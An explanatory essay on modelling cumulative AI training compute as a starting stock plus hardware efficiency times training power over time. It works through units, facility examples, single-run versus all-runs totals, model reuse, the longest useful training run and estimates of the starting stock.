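# Modelling cumulative AI training compute as a starting stock plus hardware efficiency times power over time

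## What the model says and what its terms measure

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic that computers carry out to produce an artificial intelligence (AI) system. It has grown fast: Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, put the growth for the most notable systems at 4.1 times a year since 2010, and they count it among the main drivers of better performance. People who forecast AI progress therefore often begin by forecasting compute. One way to do that is to keep a running total. The forecaster starts from the operations that developers have already performed, estimates how many further operations each unit of electricity will yield, multiplies by the power that developers devote to training, and adds up the result over time:

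C(t) = C₀ + ∫₀ᵗ E(s) P(s) ds

*The Race to Efficiency* (Lu, 2025) sets out the formula in this form. The formula uses only a few concepts, most of them from school physics.

### The basic quantities

Most current AI systems are neural networks. A network uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to turn an input into an output. A language model takes in text and gives a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. Training sets the parameters. The computer runs a batch of text through the network, compares the predictions with the tokens that followed, works backwards to find how each parameter contributed to the error, and adjusts all of them slightly. It repeats this batch by batch, over trillions of tokens. A training run is this whole process from start to finish.

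The loss measures how bad the predictions are. For a language model, it is the average of −ln p over many tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and it is measured in nats per token. The loss would be ln 2, or about 0.69, if the model always gave the correct token a probability of one half, and zero if it always gave that token a probability of one.

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. Training a dense large language model, which uses every parameter to process every token, takes about six FLOP per parameter per token. The European Commission (2025) applies this rule in its guidelines on the EU's AI Act to a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, and gets 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. This total is a count of operations, while a chip's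 speed is a rate, measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Many authors write "FLOPs" for the count and "FLOPS" for the rate, so it is worth checking which one a number refers to.

A joule (J) is a unit of energy, and a watt (W) is one joule per second. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts (MW) uses 100 million joules every second, about as much as 80,000 American households at the average consumption that Pilz and colleagues use.

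### The formula and its units

| Symbol | Quantity | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| C(t) | Cumulative compute: all training operations performed up to time t | FLOP |
| C₀ | Starting stock: the part of that total that predates the forecast | FLOP |
| E(s) | Efficiency: useful training operations per joule of electricity | FLOP/J |
| P(s) | Training power: electrical power devoted to training | W |
| E(s)P(s) | Throughput: operations performed per unit of time | FLOP/s |

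The letter s stands for any moment between the start of the forecast, at 0, and the date of interest, t. Efficiency and power can both change from one moment to the next. Multiplying them gives

FLOP/J × J/s = FLOP/s,

because the joules cancel. A rate multiplied by a number of seconds is a count of operations, and the integral sign is an instruction to do this multiplication for each short stretch of time and add up the results. The outcome is in FLOP, like C₀, so the two can go into one sum. The check is worth repeating whenever inputs come from different places. Lu's 2025 paper, for one, expresses efficiency in PFLOP per year per megawatt (a PFLOP is 10¹⁵ FLOP), and one of those units equals about 32 FLOP per joule.

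Counting chips instead of electricity can give the same total. For a period in which the hardware does not change, the European Commission gives C = N · L · H · U, where N is the number of chips, L is the number of seconds they run, H is the peak speed of each chip, and U is the fraction of that peak they achieve. If the number of chips changes, a developer applies the formula to each period and sums the results, which is a discrete version of the integral. N · H · U and E · P both measure throughput. The model uses electricity because E and P change for different reasons (E rises with better chips, P with more power stations and grid connections) and because Pilz and colleagues expect power to be the main constraint on further growth. A forecaster who expects chips to run short first may do better with the Commission's version.

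### Two stocks with one name

The word "compute" covers two different stocks, and confusing them is probably the easiest mistake to make with this formula.

Installed capacity is the stock of machines. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports an estimate from January 2026 by Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, that the world's AI chips together matched more than 15 million Nvidia H100 chips and needed over 10 gigawatts of power. At the H100's peak of 989 trillion operations a second (989 TFLOP/s) on 16-bit numbers, that is a combined peak speed of about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP/s. Cumulative compute, C(t), is the total number of training operations performed so far. It can't be calculated from the number of chips alone, because some chips may be idle or answering users' questions instead of training models. Capacity can also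 shrink when owners retire old chips, while C(t) can only grow or stay the same.

The growth rate of the chip stock cannot be used as the growth rate of cumulative compute either. Epoch AI estimates that the global stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, where "stock" means the chips. Suppose a developer's capacity triples overnight, from one unit of operations per year to three. If the developer had performed one unit in total before then, its cumulative total rises from one to four over the next year, a factor of four. If it had performed five, the same tripling raises the total from five to eight, a factor of 1.6.

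A chain of steps that begins with spending links the two stocks. Take xAI's Colossus, the leading supercomputer in March 2025. Pilz and colleagues estimate that its hardware cost $7 billion, which bought 200,000 chips with a combined peak of 2.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. If the chips achieve 40% of their peak when they train a model, throughput is 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Sustained for a year, this adds about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP to the cumulative total. The step from spending to capacity is the least certain, because Pilz and colleagues consider their hardware costs accurate only to within a factor of about three. Those costs also exclude the building, electricity and maintenance.

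Money spent on chips therefore affects C(t) in two steps. Purchases add to the stock of chips, and running those chips adds to the stock of operations. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for October 2026 reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. These sales are a flow into the first stock, capacity. If sales stopped tomorrow, capacity would stop growing at once, but C(t) would keep rising at a steady pace for as long as the existing chips kept training. Similarly, a boom in orders would show up in C(t) only after the chips had arrived and run for a while.

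### A facility of 100 megawatts

Take a facility that devotes 100 MW to training, a size that the leading AI supercomputers first passed in 2024, and suppose that it gets 2.5 × 10¹¹ useful operations out of every joule. Its throughput is

10⁸ J/s × 2.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/J = 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s.

A year has about 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds, so the facility performs about 7.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year. If its owner doubles the power after twelve months and keeps the same kind of chips, the second year adds 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, for a two-year total of 2.4 × 10²⁷.

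The efficiency figure follows from the H100's specifications and two corrections. At its peak the chip performs 989 TFLOP/s and is rated at 700 W, which would make 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP per joule. No facility gets that much, first of all because chips are not the only things in it that use electricity. Pilz and colleagues multiply chip power by 2.03 to allow for ordinary processors, network switches and storage, a factor they take from the specifications of an Nvidia server with H100s. They multiply again by the facility's power usage effectiveness, the ratio of all the electricity that the site takes in to the part that reaches the computing equipment, for which their estimate in 2025 is 1.10. The rest goes on cooling and on losses in power conversion. Each chip thus accounts for

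700 W × 2.03 × 1.10 ≈ 1,560 W,

and 100 MW supports about 64,000 of them. At the price of Colossus's hardware that is an outlay of some $2.2 billion.

The other correction is for utilisation. Chips in a training run spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another, and Pilz and colleagues assume that they achieve 40% of peak on average, or 396 TFLOP/s for an H100. Dividing by 1,560 W gives 2.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/J. Efficiency measured at the site's electricity supply is therefore a factor of 5.6 below the chip's data-sheet figure, and a forecast that used the data-sheet figure for E would be too high by that factor from the first day.

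*The Llama 3 Herd of Models (2024)*, Meta's account of how it built a language model with 405 billion parameters, gives direct evidence on utilisation. It reports 380 to 430 TFLOP/s per chip on up to 16,384 H100s, which is 38% to 43% of peak. The European Commission assumes 50% in its worked examples, which would raise the facility's efficiency to 3.2 × 10¹¹ FLOP/J, but Meta's measurements support the lower value. Meta's run also had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, mostly from faulty hardware, and somewhat over 90% of the time went into useful training. If the facility lost a tenth of its year, it would perform 7.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP instead of 7.9 × 10²⁶.

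The electricity figure is less settled. The 1,560 W per chip is a peak requirement, the power a site must be able to supply when every processor is fully busy. Pilz and colleagues note that average consumption is usually only a fraction of this. Among supercomputers for which they had both numbers, peak exceeded average by a factor of 1.5. Lu also uses a lower figure. He spreads the 30.8 million chip-hours of Meta's run over a year and gets an average of 3.5 MW, which implies about 1,000 W per chip. At that draw, the same chips would deliver about 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per joule. Either figure works, provided that E and P are based on the same measure of power. A forecast that starts from a site's rated supply, as the 100 MW here does, should use the lower efficiency, and one that starts from metered consumption should use the higher. Combining rated supply with the higher efficiency would overstate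 the number of operations by more than half.

Meta's run took 30.8 million chip-hours, or roughly 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 400 TFLOP/s per chip, so the facility could do about eighteen such runs in a year.

### Where the formula comes from

Scaling laws are empirical rules by which a model's loss falls as a power of its training compute. They treat compute as a fixed budget and predict the loss from a given number of FLOP, but they don't account for how long the FLOP take to perform or how much electricity they need. Lu wanted to include time and efficiency, so in January 2025 he replaced the fixed budget in the scaling law with the integral's running total of compute.

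To get a result he could solve on paper, Lu assumed that efficiency doubles at a constant rate, γ times a year, and that power stays at a constant average, P₀. The general formula requires neither assumption. He calls constant power an upper bound on performance, arguing that fluctuations and poor allocation can only slow progress. That argument holds for waste, but a developer that keeps adding power will exceed the supposed bound. Pilz and colleagues report that the power needs of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every year between 2019 and 2025.

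Lu's E is also broader than the one in the example above. It includes improvements in algorithms and software as well as chips, and it counts operations in Lu's own unit, logical compute, which treats every model as dense and in uniform precision, whatever shortcuts the real run took. The 100 MW facility's 2.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/J counts operations the chips actually execute, so it has to be converted before it is used in Lu's equations for a model that takes such shortcuts.

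Lu (2026), *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, is a shorter paper from March 2026 that presents the model again. It states efficiency in logical FLOP per joule, renames the doubling rate β, and keeps power constant. It also adds a loss floor, the loss that no amount of compute removes, and corrects the formula for the compute exponent, κ. This exponent follows from two others in the scaling laws: α, for how loss falls with the number of parameters, and β (unrelated to the doubling rate), for how it falls with the amount of data. The appendix of the 2025 paper gives κ = α/(α + β), which would be one half whenever α and β are equal, about ten times the 0.048 that Lu uses in the same paper. The 2026 paper gives the correct formula, κ = αβ/(α + β).

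Both papers are single-author preprints that offer a framework without testing it empirically. Neither starts the model at a past date and compares its output with what happened next. Lu calls validation against real data crucial in the first paper but leaves it to future work, and describes the second paper's contribution as "interpretive and unifying", not as a new fitted law. The numbers in the first paper need checking before anyone reuses them. In its only comparison of real systems, Lu calculates that the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 is 17 times as efficient as Meta's model, using logical compute totals that differ by a factor of 1.2. The parameter and token counts he lists imply a factor of 12. One of those counts is also wrong, because Lu gives Meta's model 2.0 trillion training tokens, while *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* mentions a change of settings made after 2.87 trillion.

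None of this makes the formula wrong. If someone knew C₀ and measured E and P at every moment, the sum would be correct by definition. Only the projections used in it can be wrong, such as a constant doubling rate or constant power.

### What the formula leaves open

The formula gives an amount of compute. Most people who build such a forecast want to know the year in which AI systems will reach some level of performance, so they also need a rule for how much compute that level requires. Lu uses a scaling law, and others use different rules. The forecaster then finds the time t at which C(t) reaches the required number of FLOP.

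The time needed then depends heavily on the second rule. If that rule puts the requirement at 10²⁸ FLOP, the 100 MW facility needs almost 13 years to reach it, assuming it starts with no accumulated compute and never changes. If the true requirement is 10²⁷ FLOP, the facility needs 15 months.

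## Deciding which compute to add up

The 100 MW facility would need almost 13 years to reach 10²⁸ FLOP, and nobody trains a single model for that long. Its owner would train many models in that time, and if each started from random parameters, none would be trained with anything close to 10²⁸ FLOP. The 13-year answer therefore makes sense only if 10²⁸ FLOP is the total a developer must have used across all its models. If one model needs that much, the facility as described will never produce it. The forecaster has to decide which operations to count, because the formula adds up whatever is included.

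### Three possible totals

Single-run compute is the number of operations behind one model, from its random starting parameters to the finished product. All-runs compute is everything that a developer, or the whole world, has performed for training so far. This is what Lu's formula literally adds up. Recent-window compute is the number of operations in the last d months, where d is the length of a training run. It approximates the largest run that a developer could have just completed if it had put all its training power into one model. The same formula gives it by subtraction:

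W(t) = C(t) − C(t − d) = ∫ E(s) P(s) ds, taken from t − d to t.

The starting stock C₀ cancels once the forecast has run longer than d, so a forecaster who uses the window needs C₀ only for the first few months.

Scaling laws describe single training runs. In Lu's 2026 derivation of the link between loss and compute, the parameters and tokens of one model determine C. Two separate runs of 10²⁵ FLOP produce two models with the same loss, and neither reaches the loss that the law predicts for 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. With the exponent of 0.048 from Lu's first paper, the difference in loss is only about 3%, so the mistake of adding the runs together is easy to overlook. But because the exponent is so small, a small error in loss leads to a large error in compute, and therefore in the date.

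The gap is even wider for the world as a whole. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimates used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Extrapolating the trend gives about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. Two hundred runs of 10²⁶ FLOP add up to 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, but each run produces a model trained with only 10²⁶. Even a single company's total includes experiments that never become part of a released model. Epoch AI has estimated the share of compute used for such experiments at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai.

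How much the choice matters depends on how fast compute grows. Lu's main example asks when a developer will have about 3,000 times its starting compute, if the starting stock equals one year of throughput and power stays constant. Here are the waiting times under different rules for what counts, at two of the efficiency-doubling rates that Lu considers:

| Operations counted | Efficiency doubles every two years | Efficiency doubles every six months |
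|---|---|---|
| All, including the starting stock | 20.0 years | 6.0 years |
| Those of the last twelve months | 23.6 years | 6.2 years |
| Those of the last three months | 27.2 years | 6.9 years |

The faster compute grows, the less earlier years matter to the cumulative total. If each year's operations are G times those of the year before, all the earlier years together add up to 1/(G − 1) of the latest year's operations. That is a third when G is 4, but 2.4 times the latest year when G is 1.41, equivalent to doubling every two years. The choice of which years to include therefore makes little difference to a forecast of rapid growth, but a mistake in that choice can put a forecast of a slowdown off by seven years.

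### Lu's argument for counting everything

Lu addresses this difficulty in the 2025 paper, concluding that the formula is a "multi-project roadmap" in which every phase draws on all the compute that came before, rather than the single years-long training run the equations may seem to describe. Lu's reason is that organisations develop AI systems over a series of releases. They convert existing models into larger ones, improve their data and bring in new hardware, and each new model has to reach a lower loss than the last to surpass it. The 2026 paper keeps the running total but does not repeat the argument.

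Most of this evidence instead supports a rise in efficiency. Better hardware, algorithms and software all belong in Lu's E(t), and Lu himself writes that each iteration "effectively raises efficiency". Using those improvements to justify keeping old operations in C(t) as well would count them twice in the forecast. The steady fall in loss from one release to the next also doesn't show that compute carries over, because a developer that started every model from scratch and made each run larger than the last would see the same fall.

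The last case is the reuse of trained models. When a developer starts a new run from the parameters of an old one, the earlier operations contribute to the new model, and several groups have measured how much.

### What survives when developers reuse a model

The conversion Lu has in mind, called upcycling, turns a dense model into a mixture of experts, a network that contains several parallel blocks (the experts) and sends each token through only a few of them. The developer copies the relevant blocks of the dense model several times to make the experts, adds a small router that assigns tokens to them, and continues training. *Sparse Upcycling* (Komatsuzaki et al., 2022) found this highly effective when the extra training used 10% to 60% as much compute as the original training. Two upcycled language models beat their dense counterparts by 1.5 to 2 points on SuperGLUE, a test of language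 understanding, after 46% and 55% extra training.

Those are small top-ups. Compute for the leading runs has been growing about fourfold a year, so a developer planning next year's model has a budget of around 400% of the original cost, well outside the range in which Komatsuzaki and colleagues found upcycling so effective. Liew, Kato and Takase (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, looked at what happens as the extra training gets longer. They trained dense models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters for various numbers of tokens, D₁, then upcycled them and trained the results for a further D₂ tokens. The loss followed the rule

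L = A · D₁^(−α₁) · D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log D₁) + E,

where A and the three α's are positive constants and E is here the loss floor, not efficiency. More training in the first stage lowers the first factor, so the upcycled model begins with a lower loss. But it also shrinks the exponent on D₂, so each further token helps less. Liew and colleagues suggest that the copied experts start out too close to a good solution to become different from one another, which is the whole point of having several.

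Past a certain number of additional tokens, training a mixture of experts from scratch is more efficient than upcycling a dense model. For a dense model with a billion parameters, the fitted formula puts this threshold at about 4 billion tokens, and the advantage of upcycling shrinks as the dense model gets larger. Leading developers train on trillions of tokens. The formula may not hold for the largest models, which have far more than a billion parameters, but if it's even roughly right, upcycling saves a frontier developer very little compute.

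Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, found the same pattern in other forms of reuse. In over 450 runs, they either continued training a model on new kinds of data, such as code and mathematics, or enlarged it by adding layers or widening the existing ones. The rule with the shrinking exponent fitted best every time. Leaving out the interaction between the stages raised the prediction error by a third for a small model that went on to train on code, and nearly tripled it for one that had been doubled in depth. Earlier compute seems to contribute more when the model stays the same size than when it grows. This weakens the case for a running total, because enlarging models is a large part of how developers use additional compute.

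In these experiments, it matters a good deal how a developer divides a given number of tokens between the two stages, so old and new operations don't simply add up. They do when a run stops and resumes with the same model, data and settings, because it is still a single run and everything carries over.

Distillation, in which a new model, usually a smaller one, learns from the outputs of an older "teacher" model, is harder to classify. The teacher's operations contribute by providing better training material, as do the operations an older model uses to write text for training data. But the new model still has to perform its own training operations, and the scaling laws don't specify how many FLOP of ordinary training a good teacher replaces. None of the three studies of reuse measured this. A forecaster could treat distillation as an improvement in efficiency, which at least avoids adding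 the teacher's operations to those of every model it has taught.

There is little public evidence on how much the leading developers reuse earlier models. Komatsuzaki and colleagues wrote in 2022 that most state-of-the-art networks were trained from scratch. By 2025, Liew and Kato described reuse as widely adopted. Liew and colleagues mention large mixtures of experts that began as dense models, but also cite another group's report that upcycling could slow training. OpenAI's GPT-5 may be the most telling case. Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that it used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Post-training is further training after a model has learned to predict text, for instance by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. It preserves earlier compute because it starts from the base model's parameters.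 But a smaller model is unlikely to have started from GPT-4.5's parameters, so most of the compute used to train GPT-4.5 probably contributed to GPT-5 only indirectly, if at all.

GPT-5 also shows that a newer flagship can have a smaller total than an older one, even on the single-run count. Post-training operations may not lower loss at the same rate as those in the main run, and may not be meant to lower it at all. Lu expects post-training to follow similar power laws but acknowledges that researchers haven't agreed on a mathematical form. Until they do, any performance predicted by adding both kinds of operation into one C and applying a single scaling law is a guess.

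The recent window is therefore the better choice for a forecast that relies on a scaling law, and it can include a modest allowance for reuse. All-runs compute is still useful for describing how much computing a developer has done. It could also predict performance if someone fitted a rule to it directly, but the rules in Lu's papers come from single runs.

### How long a single run can last

Using the window requires a value for d. Developers can make a model larger by training it for longer, but d cannot usefully grow indefinitely, because hardware and algorithms keep improving and a run that starts early has to use older ones.

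Suppose that a developer has a fixed budget and a deadline, and must buy all its chips at the start of the run. The throughput that the budget can buy grows at a continuous rate r. Call the throughput available at the deadline F. A run of length d has to start d years earlier, when the same money buys only F · e^(−rd), so by the deadline it has performed

F · d · e^(−rd)

operations. The factor d rewards an early start and the exponential penalises it. The derivative with respect to d is F · e^(−rd) · (1 − rd), which is zero at d = 1/r. If the throughput per dollar grows by a factor of e (about 2.72) every year, the best run lasts exactly one year.

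The peak is fairly flat. A run half as long as the best one still performs 82% as many operations, and one twice as long performs 74%. Developers who want to release a model early therefore lose little compute by shortening the run.

Astronomers worked this out before anyone applied it to AI. In *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues (1999) asked whether a scientist with a long calculation should buy a computer now or wait. They assumed that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. If the scientist waits s months before buying, a calculation that would take N months on today's machine finishes after s + N · 2^(−s/18) months. Waiting brings the finish forward only if N is more than 18/ln 2, or about 26 months. A longer calculation finishes soonest if the scientist waits until it would take 26 months and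 then starts it. For a calculation of 41.2 months, that means waiting a year, and the work is done 3.25 months sooner than if it had started at once. Gottbrath and colleagues fixed the amount of work and looked for the earliest finish, whereas the AI version fixes the finish and looks for the most work, but both give a best running time of 1/r, which is 26 months when the doubling time is 18 months.

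Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues applied the idea to AI in *The longest training run* (2022). They estimated that the computing power a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate of 0.281 a year, which alone would allow runs of 3.6 years. However, a developer that starts later also benefits from better algorithms. The best measurement they had of this improvement came from image recognition, where the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance had fallen 44-fold in seven years, a rate of 0.541 a year. The two rates add up to 0.822, which shortens the longest run to 1/0.822, or 1.22 years (just under 15 months).

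In 2025, Epoch AI repeated the calculation with newer estimates and got about 9 months. Nearly all of the change comes from algorithms. The older rate of 0.541 corresponds to an improvement of 1.7 times a year, and Epoch AI now uses 3 times (with a range of 2 to 6). Its hardware estimate barely moved, from 1.32 to 1.35 times a year. The formula gives

1 / (ln 3 + ln 1.35) = 0.715 years,

or 8.6 months, and rounding the hardware growth up to 1.4 times would only shorten this to 8.4. Epoch AI's range for the limit is 6.1 to 14.2 months, mostly because nobody knows the rate of algorithmic progress very well.

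The 9-month run maximises effective compute, which is the number of operations multiplied by a factor for how much better the algorithms have become. A run that maximised physical operations alone could last for years. The main reason to limit the run's length is that training is tied to the algorithms available when it starts.

### Rising budgets and new chips

So far we have assumed a fixed budget, but developers have been spending more each year, which seems like another reason to wait. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that investment grows at a rate of 1.03 a year. If the developer has to buy everything on the first day, adding this rate to the hardware rate cuts the limit to 9.1 months, and adding the rate of algorithmic progress as well cuts it to 6.5 months.

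A developer can also save the state of a run and continue it on more or newer chips. Money that arrives later can then go straight into the run, so the developer gains nothing by delaying the start to wait for it. Budget growth therefore drops out of the equation, leaving 1/r with only the hardware rate, or 3.6 years again. Algorithms are harder to replace during a run. In May 2026 Sevilla and colleagues added a case in which the developer can add chips during the run but has to keep its original algorithms, and found a best length of 10.2 months. That figure uses the rate of algorithmic progress they assumed in 2022. With the hardware and algorithm rates from the 2025 update and the same investment growth, their equation gives about 6.6 months.

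A developer that needs only a small part of a cloud provider's chips can wait until shortly before the deadline and then rent many chips for a short time. Sevilla and colleagues do not expect their model to apply in this case, and they concentrate on the largest runs, for which renting at short notice is less realistic.

### Do developers plan this way?

Developers apparently don't trade training time against better hardware. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, a post from a 2023 mentorship programme between Epoch AI and students at Harvard, compared the theory with 95 past training runs. If developers made this trade-off, they would use recent chips, and within any given year longer runs would tend to use less cost-effective ones. Instead, the average run used a chip that was two and a half years out of date, which roughly halved its performance per dollar, and the length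 of a run had no clear relationship with the quality of its hardware. Members of EleutherAI, an open research group, told the post's author that hardware and software progress were too hard to predict for anyone to plan around them.

The post also points to two weak assumptions in the theory. New generations of chips appear only every one to two years, so most runs are too short for a delay of a few months to bring better hardware. Chips also keep some value after a run, because their owner can use them for the next model or rent them out. Buying them shortly before a deadline is therefore much less wasteful than the theory assumes.

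The theory did better as a ceiling on run length. The longest run in the data lasted six months and exceeded only the strictest of the four limits tested, which was 5.4 months. That limit assumed that budgets grow and that chips can't be added during a run. Sevilla and colleagues had argued that competition has the same effect as a fixed deadline, even if developers don't set one. They expected the largest new model at any given moment to come from whoever started closest to the best time, and developers who train for much longer to be outclassed. A developer in a hurry to release will choose a shorter run than the theory's optimum, which also keeps the run under the ceiling.

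This is weak support, since many other theories would also have allowed runs of up to six months. But it's enough here, because a forecaster should take d from the runs that developers carry out and use the 9 months only as an upper limit. The chip-hours and chip count of Meta's Llama run, for instance, imply a length of at least 78 days. By the simple formula with a limit of 8.6 months, a 78-day run achieves about 60% of the maximum effective compute that the same budget could have delivered by the same date.

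### Growth that comes from longer runs

Run length matters for the forecast because it has been growing, and with it the compute of the largest models. Epoch AI split the growth in single-run compute since 2018 into three parts:

| Source of growth | Factor per year | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|
| Faster chips | 1.41 | 27% |
| More chips per run | 1.69 | 41% |
| Longer runs | 1.53 | 33% |

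The shares compare the logarithms of the factors, because the factors multiply. The product of the factors is 3.6 times a year, somewhat below the 4.17 that Epoch AI measures directly for training compute, because many models lack data on at least one factor. For the models with data on all three, the combined growth is 4.27 times a year, close to the direct measurement. Higher utilisation may have added another factor of 1.1 a year, but only 22 models had figures for it, and Epoch AI left it out.

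About a third of the growth came from longer training runs, and this can't continue. Chips can in principle keep getting faster and more numerous for a long time, but if runs lengthen by half every year, they soon become so long that starting later would have produced a better model. Epoch AI studied 38 large language models released since 2020 and found that run length grew slightly more slowly, by a factor of 1.4 a year. It expects the largest runs to reach the 9-month limit around May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029, so some developers may have reached it already.

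Once training runs stop getting longer, the other two factors make single-run compute grow 2.4 times a year. Over three years that multiplies it by about 14, compared with 48 if runs had kept getting longer at the old rate. Developers could make up the difference by increasing the number of chips per run by about 2.6 times a year instead of 1.7, either in larger clusters or by spreading a run over several sites.

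There is a similar gap between the growth of a developer's hardware and the growth of training runs. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that the value of OpenAI's computing hardware has been growing about 2.2 times a year, while frontier training runs have been growing about 5 times a year. Since a dollar buys around 1.35 times as much computing power each year, the hardware's capacity has grown perhaps 3 times a year. The compute used in a single run can grow faster than the developer's hardware only if the run uses a larger share of the machines or lasts longer. The share can't exceed 100%, and a run can't usefully last much longer than 9 months.

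Longer training runs don't increase throughput. A facility that trains one model for six months performs the same number of operations as one that trains two models one after the other for three months each, so E(t)P(t) is the same and only the window d differs. A forecaster who uses the fourfold yearly growth of single-run compute as the growth rate of E(t)P(t) mistakes longer runs for higher throughput, and will overestimate compute by more every year.

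## Setting the starting stock

C₀ is the only term in the formula that lies entirely in the past. Forecasters could look it up if developers published how much compute they had used, but the leading developers often don't, so outsiders have to estimate it from public details.

### Estimating the compute already performed

If the size of the model and its training data are known, the estimate is simple. For a dense network, the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token (two to pass the token through and four to work backwards) gives

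C ≈ 6ND,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, with repeated tokens counted each time. For a mixture of experts, N includes only the parameters that each token passes through. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of AI models, prefers this method to the alternative, which multiplies chip-hours by peak speed and utilisation. Developers often leave out the utilisation, and Epoch AI has to assume a value, typically 30% to 50% for large runs.

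Meta published enough about its 405-billion-parameter Llama model to estimate its training compute by both methods. Epoch AI gets 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the parameter and token counts. The 30.8 million chip-hours give 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 4.0 × 10²⁵ if those hours include the roughly 10% of the time that Meta lost to interruptions.

When a developer reveals neither the data nor the hardware used to train a model, Epoch AI sometimes estimates the training compute from benchmark scores. It fits a curve of score against compute for models whose compute is known, then reads off the compute that matches the new model's score. In tests on models with known compute, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. They are also a poor basis for a forecast that later converts compute into performance, because they were themselves inferred from performance. Epoch AI advises leaving them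 out of any analysis of how compute and performance are related.

The total also depends on which activities count as training. The European Commission tells developers to include the compute they use to generate private training data, even for samples they discard. It excludes evaluations, exploratory experiments and the training of "teacher" models used in distillation. It accepts an error of 30% either way, which suggests that even developers can't be expected to give a more precise figure.

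Adding up published estimates won't give a forecaster the all-runs total. Epoch AI's figure for a model includes the compute behind any earlier model it was built on, so adding related models would count the shared compute twice. The sum would also miss the experiments, which may be the larger problem. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024. Its figures for the cost of training GPT-4.5 range from $200 million to just under $500 million. OpenAI's all-runs stock could therefore be ten or more times the compute of its largest model.

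### Grok 4

According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run was for xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and 246 million H100-hours. Epoch AI based this estimate on what is known about the previous model, Grok-3, and an assumption about how much xAI scaled up from there. It warns that the estimate is significantly uncertain because xAI's public statements are often vague.

The two numbers are somewhat inconsistent. At the H100's 16-bit peak of 989 TFLOP/s, 246 million hours yield 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP only if utilisation was 57%, which is above Epoch AI's usual range. At 40% utilisation, they yield 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The difference could come from rounding in the assumptions or from some use of faster 8-bit arithmetic.

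Epoch AI's database uses three confidence grades for training compute estimates, with 90% intervals that extend by a factor of 3, 10 or 31 in each direction. Even the narrowest interval would run from 1.7 × 10²⁶ to 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP for Grok 4. This uncertainty matters more when the starting stock is large compared with what the developer can add each year.

### The stock in years

Dividing C₀ by present yearly throughput gives the stock in years:

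h = C₀ / (E₀P₀).

h is the time that today's machines would need to repeat all the operations in the stock. If the owner of the 100 MW facility has already performed 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as much as went into Grok 4, and now performs 7.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year, h is 0.63 years.

The value of h reflects how fast throughput grew in the past. Suppose it has always grown at a continuous rate r. Then s years ago it was E₀P₀ · e^(−rs), and adding up the whole past gives

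C₀ = ∫ E₀P₀ e^(−rs) ds = E₀P₀ / r, taken from s = 0 to infinity,

so h = 1/r. If the same growth continues for another t years, the developer adds E₀P₀ · (e^(rt) − 1)/r, and the sum simplifies to

C(t) = C₀ · e^(rt).

The cumulative total is then a pure exponential that grows at the same rate as throughput, and h never changes.

| Yearly growth of throughput | What could produce it | h |
|---|---|---|
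| 1.41 times | Faster chips alone, at the rate Epoch AI measured | 2.9 years |
| 2.8 times | Efficiency up 1.4 times, power doubled | 0.97 years |
| 4.3 times | Growth at the rate of single-run compute | 0.69 years |

The last row uses Epoch AI's growth rate, which combines chip speed, number of chips and length of run. This rate is probably too high for E₀P₀, because longer runs don't raise throughput. Without longer runs, growth is 2.4 times a year and h is 1.15 years.

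Assuming that a developer has an infinite past causes little error when growth is fast. With growth of 4.3 times a year, the last two years account for 95% of the stock. With growth of 1.41 times a year, they account for only half, so a developer that started two years ago would have an h of about 1.5 years instead of 2.9.

For the 100 MW facility, an h of 0.63 implies r = 1.58, or past growth of about 4.8 times a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports a similar rate for the training compute of frontier language models, which has grown 5 times a year since 2020. But this agreement is weak evidence, because the implied growth factor, e^(1/h), is very sensitive to h. A stock three times as large would imply growth of 1.7 times a year, and a stock a third as large would imply growth of more than 100 times a year.

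Using past growth to check C₀ works better than the reverse. Epoch AI's 90% range for growth, 4 to 6 times a year, puts the facility's stock between 4.4 and 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Even growth of 2.4 times a year would raise it only to 9.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A forecaster who knows present throughput and roughly how fast it has grown can therefore estimate C₀ within a narrower range than Epoch AI's narrowest interval.

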